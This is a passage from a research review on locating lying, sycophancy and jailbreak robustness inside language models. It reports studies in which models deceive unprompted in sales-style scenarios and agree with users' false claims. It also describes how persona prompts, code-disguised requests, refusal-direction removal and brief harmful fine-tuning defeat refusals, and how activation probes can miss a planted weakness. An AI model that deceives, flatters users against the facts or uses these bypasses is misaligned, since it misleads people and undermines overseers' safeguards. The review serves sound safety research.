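Yang and colleagues looked for the source of the rotation by replacing attention heads' outputs in honest runs with the same heads' average outputs in lying runs. An average over many statements can't contain the answer to any particular one, so this patch also avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 experiment. Patching a handful of middle-layer heads produced most of the change in both the answers and the rotation, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

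The rotation also appeared when Yang and colleagues told the model to agree with a user's false claim, and when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. It did not appear in the same form for honest mistakes. These results suggest that the model uses a general ability to transform an answer rather than a mechanism dedicated to deception. However, Yang and colleagues patched heads only for lying, so the spatial task could depend on different heads. Removing the heads used for lying and then testing the spatial task would show whether the two tasks share heads.

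### Lies that nobody requested

A model may also deceive because it has something to gain. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, placed four reasoning models in situations that reward deception without asking for it, such as selling a used car with known defects. They stopped each model's written reasoning after different sentences, sampled 50 continuations from each point, and counted how many ended in deception. In 16 to 58% of deceptive traces, depending on the model, a single sentence raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points.

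They then used attribution patching to find attention heads that affect these commitments. In every model, intervening on fewer than 10% of the heads reduced deceptive commitment, even in situations they had not used to select those heads. This makes instruction-following a less likely explanation than in the earlier studies. But they showed only a reduction in deception, with no opposite lesion for comparison.

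Ignorance is harder to rule out here. A program labels the outcomes using facts about the situation. A label of deception fits well in a card game, where a player who announces the wrong card can see the right one. It fits less well in a maze task, where a guide is rewarded more for a longer route and the program labels any move off the shortest path as deceptive. A model that misreads the maze would get the same label. Removing the extra reward for longer routes would show how many of these moves are mistakes.

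### Shared heads for lying and agreement

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether sycophancy and lying depend on the same attention heads. In twelve open models, Pandey ranked heads by how differently they write to the residual stream when a user's claim is wrong rather than right, then ranked them again by comparing false statements with true ones. The two rankings shared 40 to 87% of their top heads, far more than chance would produce. Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", although the model does not lie in it. The overlap between sycophancy heads and heads for instructed lying was lower in most models, at 25 to 74%.

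Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. The result shows that the model can become more sycophantic without getting worse at judging facts. But it fits poorly with the further claim that these heads detect false statements, since the model judged statements just as well without them. Other heads may take over that task when these are removed.

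The supporting evidence from other models is mixed. Accuracy also stayed the same in Qwen3-8B, but at 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a balanced set of true and false statements. In models with 70 billion weights, patching the shared heads still had a clear effect but removing them did not, which suggests redundancy. Pandey does not report the reverse dissociation, a lesion that impairs factual judgment but not the model's ability to resist a mistaken user.

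### Kinds of sycophancy

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether each of three behaviors could be changed without changing the other two. The behaviors were agreeing with a wrong claim (sycophantic agreement), agreeing with a correct claim (genuine agreement), and praising the user. For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means direction and added or subtracted it. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and the more affected of the other two by 1.0. The directions for genuine agreement and praise were similarly selective.

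A single tendency to agree could produce this same pattern, even though it looks like strong evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly all correct claims and almost no wrong ones, so the researchers increased sycophantic agreement and decreased genuine agreement. The table shows what would happen if both interventions changed a single tendency to agree.

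| Tendency to agree | Agrees with correct claims | Agrees with wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nearly always | Almost never |
| Raised | Nearly always | More often |
| Lowered | Less often | Almost never |

Each move changes only one column because the other is already at its limit. A harder test with questions about common misconceptions is more informative, because the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Steering was still selective on this test, but less so. The change in sycophantic agreement was about 4.5 times the largest side effect, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9.

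The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger. In the Qwen models, steering toward praise did not greatly raise sycophantic agreement or lower genuine agreement, and steering toward sycophantic agreement did not greatly raise praise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that they had no naturalistic test of praise, so this result rests on examples to which they had added flattery.

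In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In their test conversations, the assistant first corrects a false claim or declines to take a side, and the user then pushes back. For each kind of sycophancy, they trained a probe and a steering vector and tested them on the other kind, explicitly following the logic of double dissociation.

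Whether factual and opinion sycophancy were separate depended on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, the two steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 and worked about equally well on either kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. The factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed it by 11. Opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with its own vector and 19 with the factual one. Each kind therefore responded more to its own vector but also substantially to the other, so the two are at most partly separate in Llama. Pandey, using agreement on contested claims, found that the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual one in every model tested, though many of the same heads wrote to both. How many kinds of sycophancy a model has may therefore depend on the model, the definition, and whether researchers compare heads or directions.

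### A circuit for steering sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a compact refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-7B but had less success with sycophancy in the same model. Steering against a sycophancy direction at layer 20 lowered a judge model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. When they let the steering act only through 2,998 later edges, the score was 39.4, so these few edges carried nearly the whole effect. A random set of connected edges carried almost none of it.

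The model's ordinary sycophancy involved far more of the network. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared runs that instructed the model to be sycophantic with runs that instructed it not to be. Ablating 9,776 edges lowered the sycophancy score from about 82 to 20, but keeping only those edges gave a score of 27, so they were necessary but not sufficient. Keeping about 100,000 edges preserved most of the behavior.

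They also replaced parts of the layer 20 state with values from the non-sycophantic run. Replacing only the component along the sycophancy direction removed 29.7% of the model's shift toward sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. A direction can therefore be effective for controlling a behavior without containing most of what the model normally uses to produce it. The study measured sycophancy and refusal separately and did not test whether ablating the circuit for one leaves the other intact.

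### Neurons for agreement and correction

Liu and colleagues applied perturbation probing, their method for ranking MLP neurons, to sycophancy as well as refusal. They removed 20 neurons from Qwen3.5-2B and tested it in conversations where the model first answers correctly, then the user asks "Are you sure?" and suggests a wrong answer. The model gave in on 36.7% of 30 questions before the removal and on none afterward. However, removing just 10 neurons also stopped the model from correcting false claims in a user's first message, with its correction rate on 200 prompts falling from 51.5% to zero. In its own summary of the research, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 reports only the first result.

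Liu and colleagues explain both results by saying that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever it has just read, including its own correct answer. A simpler explanation is that the lesion may just make the model say "Yes", since they ranked the neurons by their effect on its preference for "No" over "Yes". This would account for both results, because "Yes" is the right reply to "Are you sure?" and the wrong reply to a false claim. In one example, the damaged model answered a claim that London is the capital of France with "Yes, that is correct", then said that the capital of France is Paris, so the lesion had changed its opening word but not its factual knowledge. Asking "Were you wrong?" instead of "Are you sure?" would separate the two explanations, because the right answer would then be "No".

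Doubling the output of 10 neurons raised the correction rate in the same model from 52% to 88%, and in Qwen3-4B from 49% to 63%. Every prompt contained a false premise, so a general bias toward "No" would also have raised this rate. Prompts with true premises would show whether the models had become better at correcting errors or just more likely to disagree.

There is also no evidence for the reverse dissociation, in which impairing factual recall spares resistance to sycophancy. Liu and colleagues could not test for it because they found no lesion that impaired factual recall. Removing 200 candidate recall neurons from Qwen3-4B lowered the model's score by at most one answer out of 16.

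### Restricted fine-tuning for honesty

Few researchers have used restricted fine-tuning to study honesty, and those who have mostly wanted to improve the model. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reruns a 2024 method, pinpoint tuning, that trains only the attention heads most responsible for sycophancy. The rerun trained 32 of 576 heads, and sycophancy on true-or-false questions fell from 24% to 3%. Zeroing those heads before training left a sycophancy rate of 43%, compared with 59% for zeroing 32 random heads. This supports the choice of heads for ablation, but training 32 random heads might have worked just as well, as random heads often did for Wang and Veitch.

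Other methods choose which components to train based on what those components represent. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses probes to select MLP neurons in a Gemma model and blocks updates to all the others. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that probes could read sycophancy from a small set of middle-layer heads, but the model may not use the information that probes can read.

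*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studies models that stop admitting ignorance after fine-tuning on a new task. The method restores the earlier values of neurons that matter for honesty, matter little for the new task, and changed a lot during fine-tuning. This is closer to a test of location, because it undoes a known change in chosen neurons. But the selection rule favors neurons that the new task doesn't need, so some of the selectivity comes from the rule itself, as it does when researchers prune a set difference.

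A change in behavior is not enough to show where honesty is implemented. In Pandey's experiment, training LoRA adapters to discourage sycophancy reduced it from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Yet probes trained to detect sycophancy still detected false statements about as well as before. The training seems to have changed how the models used a signal that a claim was wrong, without removing the signal.

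A study that used restricted fine-tuning to locate honesty would need to measure the model's beliefs separately from its assertions, as the MASK benchmark does, before and after training. Otherwise, a model that had learned new facts could appear to have become more honest. The study would also need to test instructed lies, agreement with users who are right and wrong, unrequested deception, and admissions of ignorance, because training one of these behaviors may leave the others unchanged. Harmless role-play and answer-reversal tasks would show whether the model had only become worse at following instructions. The study would also need the same controls as a study of refusal, which are training random parts of the model that are the same size as the chosen part, and freezing the chosen part while training the rest.

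## Evidence on where robustness is implemented

Robustness is a property of a model's performance over many inputs, including ones that an attacker designed to cause failure. A single reply can therefore show whether the model refused, and sometimes whether it lied, but not whether it is robust. Robustness may have no location of its own, because damage to any step between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it can make the model less robust.

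Suppose that, under a certain attack, a model recognizes harm 50% of the time, chooses refusal in 95% of those cases, and carries out the refusal in 95% of those. It refuses 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 45%, of the attacked requests. A lesion that halves the success rate of any one step halves the total, so lesions would make all three steps look equally important. Improving each step would show that they differ, because raising recognition to 95% brings the total to 86%, while perfecting either of the other steps brings it only to 47.5%. Recognition limits refusal the most under this attack, but that doesn't make it a robustness mechanism, and a different step could be the main limit under another attack.

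Removing part of a network can make attacks less successful. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, took a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal had already been disabled and skipped the layers whose activations most strongly marked a prompt as a jailbreak. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behavior on 94% of harmless prompts. The skipped layers can't be what makes a model robust, since skipping them helped. More likely, the jailbreaks depended on them. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer can distinguish jailbreaks from other prompts without causing the jailbreak behavior.

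### Hard inputs and the resource question

Suppose a lesion makes jailbreaks succeed more often but leaves refusals of direct requests intact. This could mean that robustness has a separate mechanism, but it could also be a resource artifact. If a model's refusal margin is 6 on a direct request and 2 on a disguised version, a lesion that lowers both by 3 leaves margins of 3 and −1. The model still refuses the direct request but now complies with the disguised one, even though refusing both depends on the same mechanism.

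Some evidence suggests that models rely on the same signal for attacked requests as for direct ones. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful requests before and after four kinds of attack modified the requests. In three models, successful attacks shifted the activations away from the refusal direction far more consistently than expected by chance. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its average on the unmodified requests, nearly all the attacks failed.

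The shift in the activations is better evidence than the reset, because the attacks themselves produce the shift. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might stop an attack that had worked in some other way.

Yu and colleagues then trained the models to refuse, removing the refusal direction from their activations during part of the training. They compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over three judge models.

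| Model | Further training | No attack | Optimized suffix added | Request rewritten by another model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Direction removed | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
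| Mistral-7B | Direction removed | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 |
| Gemma-7B | Ordinary | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-7B | Direction removed | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 |

The two trained versions of Gemma handle direct requests equally well but differ greatly under attack. A single resource could still explain this, because if direct refusals are already near their maximum, the second version could have much more of the resource without refusing more direct requests.

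Llama's results are harder to explain that way. The version with ordinary training does better on direct requests, and the other version does better under attack. A single resource can't produce this crossover if having more of it never hurts. But the difference on direct requests is only 2.7 points, or about five of the 200 requests, and the other two models show no clear crossover. A lesion that impaired direct refusals but spared refusals under attack would be much stronger evidence of separate mechanisms.

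Some attacks still succeeded against the improved models by moving the conversation into another language or an informal dialect. Yu and colleagues attribute this to having calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions. A model's robustness can therefore be limited to certain kinds of input.

### Coupling recognition to refusal

*HARC* is a training method based on the finding that recognizing harm and refusing are separable. The paper first measures how similar the harmfulness and refusal directions are at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, they stay nearly perpendicular through most of the network.

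Attacks differed in which of the two signals they suppressed. At layer 27 of Llama, prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts rewritten to sound innocent did the reverse, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. A search for the component that fails under attack could therefore have three different results, depending on the attack. With the persona and innocent-sounding prompts, both signals were strong once the model was writing its harmful answer, but this was too late to stop it.

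*HARC* trains LoRA adapters so that harmful requests activate both directions and harmless ones activate neither, at the end of the prompt and during the first 32 tokens of the reply. The average attack success score (0 to 1) fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. The models also refused fewer harmless but alarming-sounding questions, so they had not simply learned to refuse more.

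The training measured these directions at only four layers, 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen, which doesn't show that robustness is located there. In Llama, the training could change every layer. The developers report training 84 million adapter weights, which matches the total for adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices in 32 layers (2,621,440 weights per layer at the rank they used, or 83.9 million in total). The angle between the two directions barely changed before layer 25, but the weights in those earlier layers may still have changed in ways that helped.

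The developers also tried leaving out parts of the training objective. The table gives the average attack score over three of the four attacks.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Refusal examples, with harmless replies kept unchanged | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Same, plus coupling in the prompt | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Same, plus coupling in the reply | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Same, plus coupling in both | 0.12 | 0.17 |

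Much of the improvement came from the refusal examples, and coupling added further improvement. At least in Llama, coupling in the prompt alone or the reply alone worked about as well as coupling in both, so the gain doesn't depend on intervening at one particular point in the text. Coupling changes a relationship between two signals, which several parts of the network could maintain.

Requests disguised as code remained the main weakness, with scores falling only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. The developers explain that coupling can strengthen an existing harm signal but can't create one, and these requests produce almost no harm signal at the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was also enough to undo the method's protection.

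### What latent adversarial training changes

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while teaching it to respond correctly. Latent adversarial training applies the attack to the activations instead of the prompt. In the usual method, as described in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), a search finds a change to one layer's activations that makes the model answer a harmful request, and training then teaches the model to refuse despite that change. This takes much less compute than searching for attacking prompts.

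*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examined how latent adversarial training affects refusal in Llama 2 7B. The study compared the original chat model with one trained against changes to activations at layer 4 and one trained against changes to the token vectors at the input. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers took the difference between the activations on that request and on a harmless counterpart. They then found the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

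| Model | Variation in the top two directions | Refusals after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 54% | 20.4% |
| Trained against changes at the input | 49% | 38.1% |
| Trained against changes at layer 4 | 74% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal out. They conclude that the more concentrated refusal became easier to remove. The comparison with the original model supports this only weakly, because the 95% intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap, but the comparison with training at the input is clearer.

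Removing the refusal direction was most effective at layer 14 in all three models, including the one trained against changes at layer 4. The layer researchers attack during training therefore doesn't determine which layer of the resulting model is most vulnerable.

Training data can have the opposite effect. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, varied opening phrases spread refusal over more dimensions and made it harder to remove.

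He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, ran an experiment closer to restricted fine-tuning on language models trained as classifiers. They froze the model and trained only a small correction to the activations at one layer. Corrections in early or middle layers improved robustness, but those in very late layers generally did not. Correcting only the last token also failed, because attention brought in the effects of the attack from other tokens.

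*HARC* targeted late layers, which seems to conflict with this result. But its adapters could change the whole network, whereas He and colleagues' correction had to work from one layer. Their result may show only where a correction can work, which must be after the attack has affected the activations and early enough for the remaining layers to use the corrected values. Many layers can meet both conditions without containing a robustness mechanism.

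### Critical layers in image classifiers

Researchers had asked similar questions about image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided networks into six modules, then reset and retrained some of them while freezing the rest. They retrained parts of ordinary networks on attacked images and parts of adversarially trained networks on clean images.

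On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, networks were robust only if their early layers had been trained on attacked images. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its accuracy on clean images. A shared resource could produce this single dissociation. It is harder to explain in that way why resetting an early layer in an ordinary network often made it more robust, because losing a shared resource should not improve performance.

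In ResNet-18, a common image network, the gains accumulated over roughly the first seven layers, with no single decisive part. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset, the middle modules also mattered more.

In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a different answer for ResNet-18 on the same small pictures. For each layer, they searched for the most damaging change to the weights, up to 10% of the weights' size. Before these changes, the adversarially trained network classified 53.63% of attacked images correctly. Changing one layer in the last stage lowered this by 53.03 percentage points, while changing the least critical layer lowered it by 2.86.

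Siddiqui and Breuel tested which layers need adversarial training for the network to become robust, while Zhu and colleagues tested where damage to a trained network does the most harm. Zhu and colleagues measured that harm only on attacked images, so a layer could rank as critical because the network needs it to classify any image, attacked or not.

Zhu and colleagues' ranking was also of limited use for predicting the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Training the most critical layer on clean images left robust accuracy at 52.48%, only about a point below the original. Training the least critical layer gave 53.65%, but the researchers had blended the old and new weights to keep robustness from falling by more than 0.1 points, which may account for some of the advantage. Training the two least critical layers together gave 52.47%. The researchers had scored each layer with the others held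 fixed, so the scores could not predict the effect of changing two at once.

### Safe outputs with altered representations

A network can behave robustly while its hidden layers remain fragile. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that small changes to the hidden layers of adversarially trained image classifiers could still cause errors. This raises the question of whether a language model's refusals and the representations behind them can change independently.

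Refusal directions often shift during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, alignment with the original refusal directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63 as the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. But both changed steadily over the same training run, so the correlation can't show that one caused the other.

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained three models to keep refusing in normal use but comply after a small, fixed change to the activations at one middle layer. The training also moved the models' activations in the middle layers toward those of an openly harmful model. The table compares each original model with its altered version.

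| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct harmful requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Compliance after an optimized small change to activations | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning needed for 80% compliance | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

All three models kept their ordinary refusal behavior but became much less robust. Random changes of the same size as the optimized ones made the models comply with at most 12% of requests. Jiang and colleagues copied middle-layer activations from the altered models into the originals, which then complied with 17 to 55% of harmful requests. When the originals received their own activations instead, they complied with 0 to 13%. The altered activations could therefore produce harmful answers even though the altered models normally refused.

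A monitor that reads one set of activations can miss a change that appears in another. A probe trained on activations from the reply to distinguish refusals from harmful answers scored the original and altered models almost identically. The difference appeared at the last token of the prompt, where the altered model's activations resembled the harmful model's in the middle layers and moved back toward the original's by the output.

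These models are a useful test of what an intervention can locate because the researchers built the weakness themselves. In Gemma, they trained the weakness at layer 13. Adding the harmful direction there at 6% of the usual activation size raised compliance from 0 to 96%, but had no such effect at any other layer. Adding a random direction at layer 13 had no effect. These results fit a specific weakness better than a general shortage of some resource. However, the altered models also began complying sooner when fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data, so the damage extended beyond the one change they had been trained to respond to.

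An experimenter who identified layer 13 would have located the weakness correctly, but this would not show that layer 13 had made the original Gemma robust. The training could have introduced a way around refusal that the original model did not have.

Jiang and colleagues don't claim that such models arise in ordinary training. They tested four released models with safety training and found no large effect. The clearest sign of an effect was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push along the harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a random push of the same size.
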